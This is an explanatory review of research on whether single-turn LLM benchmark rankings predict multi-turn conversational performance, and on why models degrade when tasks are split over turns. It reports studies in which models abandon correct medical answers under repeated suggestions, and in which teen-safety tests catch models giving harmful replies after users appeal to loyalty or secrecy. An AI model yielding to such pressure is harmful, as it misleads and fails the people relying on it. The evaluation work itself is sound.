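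Multi-turn training has been less useful on mathematics problems. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared two versions of a three-billion-parameter model, one trained on single attempts at grade-school problems and the other on several turns with simple feedback. Both versions did about equally well when they had eight turns to solve a problem, but the multi-turn version did worse when they had only one. The single-turn version also did about as well with eight separate attempts as with eight turns of feedback, so the feedback gave it hardly any useful information. Single-turn ability carries over well when later turns are just further attempts at the same problem, but it is less clear that it does when the user adds new requests along the way.

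### The kind of conversation TurnWiseEval covers

Every question is self-contained, so the 0.98 correlation applies only to conversations in which the model needs nothing from earlier turns to answer. Losses still occurred in these conversations, which suggests that the presence of earlier turns can by itself make replies worse, or at least less appealing to the judge.

Because the conversation history is supplied, models also don't have to continue from their own earlier mistakes. When Graf and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo write the earlier replies, no Absolute score changed by more than 1.7 points, and the order of the models on that score stayed the same. However, this check covered only six versions of Olmo 3 7B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were not deliberately wrong, so it doesn't test how a model continues after making a serious mistake itself.

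All the scores also come from a single judge and a single run of each test. In the Self comparison, a judge's bias toward one company's style largely cancels out, because both replies come from the same model. But a judge that gives little weight to whether a reply fits the conversation would still miss part of what people notice, and that error would affect every model's score.

### Coding agents and medical questions

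Rankings change more in some tests where later turns give the model new information or another chance. *UserSWE* (2026) counts the software tasks that coding agents have solved after each of eight turns. Of its four leading agents, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most in the first turn, while GPT-6 Astra was last through the third turn but first by the eighth. The four agents' final scores were close, ranging from 76.4% to 81.9% of tasks solved.

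Coding tasks have a definite result, so this test measures success rather than preference. It still shows, with recent models, that the agent that starts best doesn't necessarily gain the most from the user's later messages. The paper also ranks the agents on 42 published single-turn tasks, where Claude Fable 5.1 has a large lead. That ranking is rough because each task is worth 2.4 percentage points, but anyone who used it to choose an agent for eight turns of work would have chosen the wrong one.

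For medical questions, *AutoMedic* (2025) compares models' accuracy on exam-style questions from six datasets with their accuracy when they work through the questions in a conversation. Models that did well on the exam-style questions generally also did well in conversation, so much of the ranking held. But every model was less accurate in conversation, and two of them, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Med42-v2-70B, fell much further than the rest on most of the datasets.

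### Teenagers' conversations and a correlation of 0.73

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 open-weight models on risks that teenagers in China might bring to a chatbot, such as bullying, online strangers and spending on livestreams. The test has 715 single-turn items and 100 four-turn conversations. The user's messages are fixed in advance, but each model continues from its own earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each single-turn reply and each whole conversation from −2 for clearly helping with something dangerous to +2 for a safe and useful response.

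The rankings from the single-turn and multi-turn parts had a Spearman correlation of 0.73. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth in the single-turn part to first in the multi-turn part, while InternLM2.5-20B fell from first to third and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

This looks like a much weaker link than TurnWiseEval's 0.98, but several things could have lowered it besides the added turns. The two parts have different items, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the multi-turn items deliberately rely on the conversation history. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is also wide, from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. And any test with a limited number of items ranks models partly by luck, which lowers its correlation with every other test:

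observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

The reliability of a test is the correlation it would have with a second version made from new items of the same kind. Suppose the single-turn part has a reliability of 0.95 and the smaller multi-turn part 0.8. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.73 by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, about 0.87, would give a true correlation of about 0.84. Wang and colleagues could estimate the actual reliabilities by splitting each part's items into random halves and comparing the rankings from the two halves.

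The conversations are more useful for finding models' faults than for ranking them. In one, a teenager worries about losing their place on a streamer's list of top donors. In the third message, they mention borrowing money from a classmate and secretly spending family money they weren't allowed to touch. The fourth message says only that the stream starts again tonight and that they want to send more gifts. A model that considered only the fourth message could treat this as ordinary overspending and give harmless budgeting advice, which would fail to address the borrowing and secret spending.

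The leading models had different weaknesses in these conversations. GLM-4-32B received negative grades in six of the ten where the user befriends the model and then appeals to its loyalty or asks it to keep a secret. InternLM2.5-20B received them in only four of those, but in six of the ten where a late message refers back to something risky said earlier. Neither problem can show up in a test with one user message.

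The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grades somewhat harshly. A human annotator gave the same grade in 73.3% of 150 cases and a more lenient one in 38 of the other 40. If the judge is equally strict with every model, this lowers the scores but does not change the ranking.

### Which multi-turn ability the ranking measures

A single-turn benchmark's correlation with multi-turn performance also depends on which conversational skills the multi-turn test covers. Ye and colleagues ranked 22 models separately on six such skills. The ranking for tracking constraints that change during the conversation correlated at only 0.47 to 0.64 with the rankings for four of the other skills. In the dinner example, a model that reliably remembers the nut allergy may still keep planning for four people after the user says ten are coming.

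If rankings on different multi-turn skills correlate only this weakly, no single-turn benchmark can predict all of them well. For example, if a benchmark correlated at 0.95 with the ranking for remembering facts, and that ranking correlated at 0.5 with the one for changing constraints, the benchmark's correlation with the second skill would have to lie between about 0.2 and 0.75. This follows from the same arithmetic that limits what a benchmark's agreement with Arena can prove. Whether a single-turn ranking holds in multi-turn conversation can therefore be answered clearly only for a particular kind of conversation.

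Differences in average scores between single-turn and multi-turn tasks have the same problem. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, reports an average score of 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn ones, but its multi-turn tasks may simply be harder.

### Shorter and longer conversations in AttuneBench

For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 participants had 200 conversations with chat models about subjects such as money, family and religion, and recorded how they felt and which replies they preferred. Eleven newer models then read the conversations turn by turn and predicted these answers. No model's results differed reliably between the 162 conversations of up to six turns and the 38 longer ones, which seems at first to show that length hardly matters.

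However, every participant had to complete at least five turns, and the longest conversation had 11, so the comparison is between medium and slightly longer conversations, with no single-turn condition. The models were also mostly judging someone else's conversation rather than holding one, and a model can recognize that a reply was too pushy and still write pushy replies.

Finding no reliable difference is also weak evidence that the ranking stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.18 points higher on the longer conversations, and Mistral Large scored 1.30 points lower. Those differences are small on a 100-point scale, but the best and worst models were only 4.2 points apart overall. With 38 long conversations, the test could have missed changes large enough to reorder the middle of the ranking.

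The models' performance did change within conversations, which an average over the whole conversation hides. The researchers divided each conversation into thirds and checked how often the models correctly answered yes-or-no questions about a reply, such as whether it had acknowledged the user's feelings. Across all models, accuracy fell from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last, and nine of the 11 models showed a significant drop. The models' skill at recognising emotions was instead highest in the middle third.

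### When the task changes along with the turns

Some studies compare a ranking from Arena or from fixed questions with one from a more interactive task. These comparisons help show how well a score generalizes to other tasks, but a low correlation may have nothing to do with conversation length.

*Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In Taboo, for example, one copy of a model describes a word without using certain other words, and another copy tries to guess it. A program scores each model by multiplying the share of games it finishes without breaking the rules by its average quality score in those games. A model that finishes 90% of its games with an average quality of 70 out of 100 gets 63 points.

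Hakimov and colleagues compared five models' English scores with LMArena's ranking and found a Kendall correlation of 0.60, meaning that eight of the ten pairs of models were in the same order. A random ordering of five models would do at least as well about one time in nine, and the researchers call the correlation descriptive only. Much of the disagreement comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which ranked third in the games but 91st on LMArena. Its third place is also uncertain, because it led GLM-5.2 by only 2.6 points and each model played the games once per language.

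Nemotron-3-Ultra may follow rules well over several turns and still write replies that people don't enjoy. But the games differ from Arena in both length and what counts as success, so the study can't show which difference matters more. Other results suggest that the type of task matters a lot. The games' ranking had a correlation of 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and zero with BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web.

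In a study of voice assistants, benchmark scores correlated weakly with user preferences even without added turns. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, collected 7,500 votes from 484 people on six systems that take spoken questions and answer in text. They compared the systems' win rates with results from 20 existing speech benchmarks, and no benchmark had a Kendall correlation above 0.33. GPT-4o ranked first on more of the benchmark tasks than any other system, but people preferred a simple combination of speech-recognition software and a small text model, Llama 3 8B.

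Every vote in this study followed a single exchange. The gap arose because the benchmarks tested skills such as recognising accents and emotions, while most users wanted a good answer to an ordinary question. A similar mismatch could explain part of any low correlation between a fixed benchmark and real conversations. To attribute a low correlation to the number of turns, researchers have to keep the requests the same, as Graf and colleagues did.

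Real users complicate this further because they decide what to tell the model. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer questions from a set of 396 multiple-choice items by conversing with one of two models. A model's accuracy when given a question directly did not predict the accuracy of a person working with it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People may leave out half the question or ask only about the part they find difficult. With only two models, the study provides little evidence about rankings, but its 7,336 conversations are good evidence that a model's level of performance on direct questions doesn't carry over to conversations with users.

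### Earlier studies with human judges

In *Llama 2* (2023), human raters compared Meta's chat models with competitors on about 4,000 single-turn and multi-turn prompts. The paper reports that Meta's models beat other open models on both kinds, but the raters judged only the last reply of each multi-turn conversation.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) later reported a larger set of human judgements on the Llama 2 chat models. In this study, 2,104 paid annotators compared four sizes of the model with GPT-3.5 on 11,291 single-turn samples and 2,081 multi-turn ones. For the multi-turn samples, other people first held conversations of 3 to 15 turns with all the models. At least three annotators then rated each pair of conversations on a seven-point scale.

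This would be a good basis for comparing single-turn with multi-turn preferences, but the paper instead tests whether scores on 160 standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, predict what people prefer. The scores correlated strongly with human preferences for most types of request. The main exceptions were safety and deliberately provocative prompts, where models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse human ratings.

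These correlations are limited evidence because they come from only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. If larger models do better on a benchmark and people also prefer larger models, the two will correlate strongly even if the benchmark has nothing to do with conversation. The thousands of votes make each model's score precise but don't increase the number of models compared. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the small sample may limit how far the results generalise.

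Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) argued for interactive tests in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*. They recorded 1,015 sessions in which people used one of four models for five tasks, including quizzes, crosswords and open conversation. TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four when answering the nutrition quiz questions alone, but people who used it as an assistant got more of those questions right than people who used any other model.

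Such reversals were in the minority, and each quiz subject had only six questions. TextDavinci was still the most useful assistant overall. Users answered 69% of questions correctly with it, against 48% to 54% with the other three. The program also sent the model only what the user had just typed, without the earlier turns. The quizzes show that people can make good use of a weak model by asking it better questions, but they don't test how well a model keeps track of a conversation.

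The open-ended conversations were closer to ordinary chatbot use. They ran for more than ten turns or 250 words, and afterwards 189 participants marked individual replies and said whether they would talk to the model again. TextDavinci scored highest for fluency, good sense and human warmth. Yet participants were just as willing to talk again to Davinci, an older type of model not trained to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues suspect this was because Davinci's replies were more specific to what the user had said. In one demonstration, they generated five replies from each model to a user who says "I have a cat." TextDavinci asked for the cat's name all five times. That is a good reply in a single-turn test, but stock replies like it could become tiresome over a longer conversation.

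## Why performance falls when a task is spread over several turns

Models lose fairly little when every message in a conversation makes sense on its own. The largest drop in win rate that Graf and colleagues found in such conversations was 7.7 points. The losses are much larger when a user reveals one request bit by bit and the model has to combine several messages to understand it. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average drop of 39%. Most of its tests check whether an answer is correct, not which reply a judge prefers, so a judge's taste can't explain the result.

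### Splitting one request into several messages

The method, which the paper calls sharding, starts with a complete instruction from an existing single-turn benchmark. One example in the 2025 preprint by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who is making snowballs. It becomes five pieces:

1. The user asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for his snowball fight.
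2. The fight is against his sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

When a task is spread over several turns, a model may answer before it has all the information. For example, suppose Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but eight melt every hour. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the problem is given in pieces and the melting is not mentioned in the first four, a model that answers after the fourth will probably say three hours. That is correct given the information so far, but the model has to change its answer when a later turn mentions the melting.

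A language model splits each instruction into pieces and rewrites them as chat messages. The first piece states the goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. The researchers then test three versions ten times each: the original instruction, the pieces together in one message, and the same pieces shuffled. They keep a problem only if both versions made from pieces score at least 80% as well as the original. Finally, two of the researchers check every problem by hand.

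GPT-4o-mini plays the user in the conversation. It has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever fits the conversation best. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user can reply that he makes 20 snowballs an hour. The tested model isn't told that the information will arrive in parts. Whenever it offers a full answer, the program scores it, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out.

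Only the best answer in a conversation counts. This favours the version of the task split over several turns, because a model that receives the whole instruction at once gets one try.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks. They ran every instruction ten times per condition, for more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over the models.

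| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| School maths problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Table captions | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Splitting the instruction lowered the score in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Command A, which gained 0.2 points on table captions.

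Splitting the instructions changed the models' ranking much less than their scores. For the 13 models that did all six tasks, average scores on complete and split instructions have a Spearman correlation of 0.95, though, as in TurnWiseEval, the models differed widely in strength. The ranking could change a lot within one task. On commands to other software, where the correlation is only 0.54, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 and from third place to twelfth, while Command A fell from 98.5 to 72.0 and stayed first.

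### What the control conditions rule out

Most of the 39% drop must come from spreading the problems over several turns, rather than from the rewriting making them less clear or leaving something out. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message. The screening step is partly responsible for this high figure, since it removed problems whose pieces didn't work, but it also means that the remaining problems can be solved from their pieces.

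Laban and colleagues ran two more conditions on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers to test whether reminders help. In the recap condition, the user ends a failed conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and listing every piece again. In the snowball condition, each message repeats all the earlier pieces before adding a new one.

| Model | Complete instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | With final recap | With constant repetition |
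|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

When every turn repeats the user's earlier messages, the model never has to look back for them. This repetition recovered only 18% of GPT-4o's performance loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's, so forgetting earlier messages probably explains only a small part of the drop.

GPT-4o failed in about 41% of ordinary split conversations, and a final message recapping all the pieces rescued 43% of those failures. Even if the failures included every problem that GPT-4o couldn't solve from a single list of pieces, giving it the same list in a new conversation should have rescued about 78% of those failures. The recap contained all the necessary information, so something already in the conversation must have made the model worse at using it, probably its own wrong answers.

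Laban and colleagues recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong start a new chat and put all their requirements into one message.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer solve a problem, or that it still can but does so less often. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues define *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of the same instruction. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Here is an invented example with ten runs in each condition:

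| Condition | Scores in ascending order | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 70, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100 | 86 | 91 | 12 |
| Several turns | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 70, 80, 80, 85, 95 | 57 | 86 | 67 |

With the usual interpolation, the 90th percentile of ten scores lies a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth. In the first row, that is 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. The 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the first score to the second, at 70 + 0.9 × 10 = 79, so the difference is 12. In the second row, the 90th percentile is 86 and the 10th is 19. The mean is a third lower than in the first row, although the model's good runs score nearly as high.

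When tasks were spread over several turns, aptitude fell by about 15% on average. Unreliability, the gap between a model's good and bad runs, rose by 112% to about 50 points. Strong models lost the most consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unreliability rose from 13 to 50, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 49 to 56 because it was already very inconsistent when given complete instructions.

These two measures make the contrast look sharper than it is. On four of the six tasks, an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model solves such a problem in anywhere from two to eight of ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, so a fall from eight successes to two would change neither number. Aptitude on these tasks therefore shows little more than whether the model can sometimes succeed. This is still useful, because the model does sometimes succeed on most problems,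 which means its failures don't come from a lack of knowledge or skill.

Reducing the randomness in how a model picks its words doesn't solve the problem. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero lowered GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8. On split instructions, it fell only from 41.0 to 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

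A single-turn benchmark that samples one reply per prompt can't measure a model's consistency, even on opening messages. Sampling several replies per prompt would measure it there, but wouldn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro loses most of its consistency when a task is split over several turns.

### Four explanations

Laban and colleagues looked for patterns in the conversations and proposed four causes. The evidence is mostly correlational, and its strength varies.

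Models may do worse over several turns partly because they answer too early. In the Python and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. An early answer requires guesses about what the user hasn't said yet, and those guesses may conflict with later messages. But models may also answer harder problems earlier, so the difference doesn't prove that waiting helps. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions raised its average score only from 59.1 to 60.2. In a single-turn test with a complete instruction, a model should answer immediately, so one that always does so loses no points.

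Models seem to build on an early wrong answer when they should discard parts of it. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, and final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to instructions given all at once. Python functions that worked were still 27% longer. For example, a model that has written a database query around a wrong guess may keep the guess and add an exception for each new requirement. In a single-turn test, the model has no earlier attempt to build on.

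**Bloated replies.** For each model and instruction, the researchers sorted the ten conversations by the average length of the model's replies. The conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest on every task except writing commands to other software, which was one of six. Differences in difficulty can't explain this gap, because the comparison is between runs of the same problem, but replies may get longer because a conversation has already gone wrong. Extra text does little harm in single-turn preference tests, where the conversation ends after one reply. These tests may even reward it, since both people and LLM judges tended to choose longer replies in AlpacaEval.

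**Neglect of middle turns.** In the summary task, the user supplies new documents in each turn and the model updates its summary. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn, 13% to those from the first, and 8% each to those from the second and third. An even split would be about 12%, so the models mainly favoured the latest documents. A test with one short message can't measure this neglect because it has no middle turns. The neglect probably matters less in the tasks with short messages, because constantly repeating earlier messages should have fixed it there but improved performance only a little.

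### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier answers mislead it, removing them should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on the 103 split maths problems with four other models, including GPT-5.2. They kept the user's messages but replaced each earlier reply with a short note that a response had been given. Accuracy partly recovered. In one conversation that went wrong with the full history, the model carried a detail it had invented in an early turn through to its final answer. In another, a reasoning error led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

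This experiment is better evidence than the patterns in the conversations, because the researchers changed only the model's earlier replies. Performance recovered only partly, so those replies don't explain the whole drop. Removing them also removes any correct intermediate results they contained.

Huang and colleagues also tested 350 real conversations of five to ten turns, with GPT-5 as the judge. Removing a model's own earlier replies from the conversation often made little difference to the quality of its later ones, and replacing them with one-sentence summaries often worked better than keeping them in full. Part of the reason is that many later messages don't depend on the model's replies, and 36.4% of those in this sample needed nothing from earlier in the conversation.

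To see how often old replies cause errors in ordinary chats, the study used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies from GPT-5.2 for this problem, called context pollution. It found context pollution in 14.3% of replies and 39.3% of conversations. In one case, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked to use another. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. A judge who read only the last request and the code might not realize that the bug came from an earlier reply.

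The earlier replies in these chats came from the original datasets, but GPT-5.2 seems to have treated them as its own. When the researchers replaced the replies with random text of the same length, it once apologised for having written garbage. Supplied replies can therefore reproduce this kind of error, but only if they contain mistakes to carry over.

When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random text, all 96 errors they retested disappeared. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors, not the amount of text. The test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a model can hardly carry over a false fact or a piece of code that has been removed. Some of the 96 errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. A second set of replies with that history would show how many.

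### Length without missing information

*Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested length more directly by putting 999 yes-or-no questions at the end of conversations of 1, 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The final question was always complete, and the models could also answer "I don't know". The earlier turns were procedural confirmations, questions on a related topic, similar questions about invented terms, or questions that pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

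Longer conversations mostly did not reduce accuracy. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose with length in all four kinds of conversation, and DeepSeek-LLM-7B's rose in three. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose with added procedural turns, hardly changed with related questions or invented terms, and fell only when the earlier turns were misleading. In those misleading conversations, Qwen2.5-7B also answered "I don't know" less often as the number of turns rose.

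All three models are small, and one of them answered correctly only 14% of the time without any earlier turns, so the gains may just mean that more conversation helped it understand the format. The study also doesn't spread one request over several turns. It does show that a drop in multi-turn performance isn't necessarily caused by length, so a benchmark that adds twenty harmless turns before each question could still miss the problem.

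### Giving up a correct answer

Models can also abandon a correct answer in later turns. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations with a test called Stick-or-Switch. The model first sees the whole question with the correct answer and one wrong one. If it chooses correctly, each later turn presents another wrong answer as a suggestion, and the model must stick or switch. One wrong switch counts as failure, so a model that resists each suggestion 90% of the time will resist three in a row only 73% of the time.

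On MedQA, a set of questions based on US medical licensing exams, the 17 models averaged 57.4% when given all the options together and 41.0% in conversation. Without three Qwen 3 models, the average drop shrinks from 16.4 points to about 7.5. Those three scored 5.9% or 6.0% in conversation despite their different sizes, which looks more like trouble with the format than a medical weakness. GPT-5.2 fell only from 90.5% to 89.8%.

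GPT-5.2 did much worse when the right choice was to reject every option. Guo and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" and again suggested one wrong answer per turn. GPT-5.2 rejected every wrong answer through the last turn on 69.5% of the MedQA questions and on about 49% in each of the other two datasets. The paper reports these results as drops of 21 to 35 points, but its starting figures are the same as the models' accuracy when the correct answer was available, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the turns caused.

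The researchers also checked whether models that had rejected a first wrong answer would accept the correct one when it came up. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 accepted the correct answer 93.1% of the time and another wrong one only 4.2% of the time. For Qwen 3 32B, the figures were 47.7% and 49.2%, close to chance.

These findings are compatible with those of Laban and colleagues, even though their models held on to earlier answers too long, because the user adds something different in each case. The melting in the snowball problem is new information that should change the answer, whereas the user in Stick-or-Switch only names another diagnosis, and nothing about the patient has changed. A good model has to tell these situations apart. Training it to change its answers more often or less often would fix one problem and worsen the other. Neither problem can appear in a single-turn test, because the model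 has no earlier answer to keep or change.

### Results with newer models

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks with newer models. The average drop was still 33%, down from 39%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

The true improvement may be smaller. According to The Decoder, the new figure compares split instructions with all the pieces in one message, while the old one compared them with the complete original instruction. Measured the new way, the original drop would be about 36%. Newer models may also have seen the problems in training, since the problems come from public benchmarks and Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* code is public. The retest also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

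The more recent *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) found smaller drops on a different task. Handa and Azad split 750 factual questions that require combining several facts across several turns, and tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without document search. Scores for how closely an answer's wording matched the correct answer fell by 17% without search and by 11.7% with it. With search, unreliability rose by 47% while aptitude hardly fell, which fits the earlier pattern.

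However, much of this loss came from the rewriting. Without search, the models lost 4.0 points in total, and they lost 2.5 of those even when they received all the pieces in one message. Spreading the pieces over several turns lowered the score by only another 1.5 points, or about 7% of the remaining score. With search, spreading them over turns didn't lower the score on average, probably because the system could search again in each turn and find documents it had missed. But when the search had found all the necessary documents in both versions, the split conversations still scored 11.6 points lower. One possible reason for the small effect without search is that a wrong name or date gives the model less to build on in later turns than a faulty program does.

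The size of the drop also varied a lot between models. With search, GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on both complete and split questions but lost 5.4 points when questions were split, while Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B led Gemma by 5.1 points on complete questions, but the two scored about the same on split ones. Even for Gemma, unreliability nearly doubled when questions were split.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (November 2026) also uses the split tasks, mainly with GPT-5-mini. It selects the problems the model failed most often, so its scores don't estimate the usual drop in performance.

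### Do real users reveal a task this way?

In the original study, the simulated user has to state the goal first, but can then give the other facts in any order and respond to the model's questions. Handa and Azad fixed the order because their pieces refer back to each other. Critics could object that people don't talk to chatbots that way, but performance fell with both the flexible and the fixed order.

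The drop in performance may depend on how finely an instruction is split, so Laban and colleagues split each of 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. Smaller pieces increased unreliability, but even two pieces raised it by 30 points, and most people have at some point sent a request and then added something they forgot. People also often leave things out. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, cited by Laban and colleagues, people who had a complete question in front of them passed on all of it only 34% of the time.

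Laban and colleagues believe their simulation underestimates the drop in performance, since real users also change their minds, misunderstand replies and stop before they have said everything. But real users can also help in ways the simulated one rarely did, for example by saying right away that an answer is wrong. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

How far performance falls probably depends on the type of task. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a document to translate, two new sentences per turn, neither model got worse. Each sentence can mostly be translated on its own, so the model doesn't have to guess what comes later. They expect the largest losses when each new message can change the whole answer, as in programming. Averaging the drop across tasks would hide this difference.

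## Benchmarks with prepared long conversations

Laban and colleagues let a simulated user decide what to reveal next. A simpler way to test long conversations is to write or collect them in advance, give every model the same fixed text, and grade the next reply.

The user's messages are scripted and are the same for every model. Some tests also supply the assistant's earlier replies. In others, each model writes all the replies itself, but the user's messages don't change in response.

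### The same request with and without its conversation

For *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prepared 168 conversations, averaging seven turns, based on four patterns they saw in real chats. The user expects the model to recall something from earlier, asks various questions about one topic, keeps refining a request, or follows up on the last reply. For the first three patterns, the researchers also wrote a single-turn version of each request that included any document or earlier instruction the model needed. In the conversations, each model continued from its own replies. GPT-4 graded most replies from 1 to 10, and simple rules scored the recall tasks.

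All 11 models scored lower in conversation, by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 2.1 for Llama 2 13B. Their single-turn and multi-turn averages have a Spearman correlation of 0.84, calculated from the paper's table. The two Llama 2 models ranked sixth and seventh on single-turn requests, ahead of both Vicuna models, but fell behind them to ninth and tenth in conversation. Graf and colleagues' correlation of 0.98 came from requests that didn't depend on earlier turns and used a supplied conversation history. Either difference could explain the lower correlation here, though with only 11 models, some of the gap may be chance.

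Kwan and colleagues then replaced the models' own earlier replies with good ones from GPT-4. On the recall tasks, this raised the scores of the four open models in this comparison from between 3.2 and 5.3 to between 7.0 and 7.3, which removed nearly all the difference between them. Good replies contain no errors to build on, and they give a weak model a pattern to copy, such as starting every answer with the letter C.

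In *MT-Bench-101*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) supply the earlier replies in their 1,388 conversations, which average three turns, instead of using the model's own. One of their 13 tasks requires the model to ask about an unclear request, and the user's prepared answer makes sense only if the previous reply asked the right question. But when they tested one small model, ChatGLM3-6B, on two tasks, its scores rose from turn to turn with supplied replies and fell with its own. They consider the rise an illusion caused by copying. To limit it, they score each conversation by its lowest-graded turn, so grades of 8, 9 and 3 give a score of 3.

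Other researchers lengthened existing tests. MT-Bench++, which Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey, adds six follow-ups to each of MT-Bench's 80 questions.

### More turns or more instructions?

Multi-IF, also from 2024, extends IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), it has 4,501 conversations in English and seven other languages. The user adds instructions turn by turn, and the model must keep following the earlier ones. Ye and colleagues report that the best model's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns.

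That fall in performance may not be caused by the turns. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that models also do worse when a single message contains more instructions. To isolate the effect of the turns, researchers would also have to test the model with all the instructions in one message. Tests that combine several turns with several constraints are still appearing, such as *ComplexIF* (2026) in November.

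### One item from history to grade

Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, tested less mechanical instructions. Their 273 conversations have five turns on average and ten at most, and the tested model writes only the last reply. One item is very close to the almond crumble:

1. A user is looking for somewhere to take his girlfriend for dinner. The assistant asks for details, and he says that they are in downtown Chicago, love Italian food and that she has a nut allergy.
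2. The assistant recommends restaurants. The user thanks it, then asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, with all ingredients listed.
3. The tested model receives this history and writes the recipes. Suppose it offers panna cotta, tiramisu and an almond cake.
4. An LLM judge sees only this reply and one question: does any of the recipes contain nuts? The answer is yes, so the model fails the item.

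People wrote a question like this for every item, so the judge is spared the hard part, which is noticing the allergy and realising that it matters for dessert. Judges agreed with human raters in about 94% of cases when given these questions, but in only 37% when given the whole conversation and a general description of what counts as failure instead.

The six models in this comparison passed only about 23% of the items, so a judge that failed every reply without reading it would have agreed with people about 77% of the time. The judge with 37% agreement did far worse, and must have passed at least half of the replies that people failed. These were 2024 models, and newer judges may do much better, but the result shows that a judge given the full conversation can still miss a detail like the almonds.

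A model can also pass a yes-or-no question for the wrong reason. A model that has forgotten the allergy passes if it happens to suggest panna cotta, fruit salad and lemon sorbet. Asking for desserts in a conversation that never mentions an allergy would show how often this happens. The question also doesn't cover the rest of the reply, including whether the recipes work.

The benchmark has four categories. The table shows the percentage of items that the two best models in the original study passed, according to human graders.

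| Category | What the model has to do | Items | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | Keep following an instruction from the first turn | 69 | 58.6 | 34.3 |
| Inference memory | Use a fact the user mentioned earlier | 113 | 37.3 | 41.5 |
| Reliable versioned editing | Find the right earlier version of a text and revise it | 41 | 24.4 | 39.0 |
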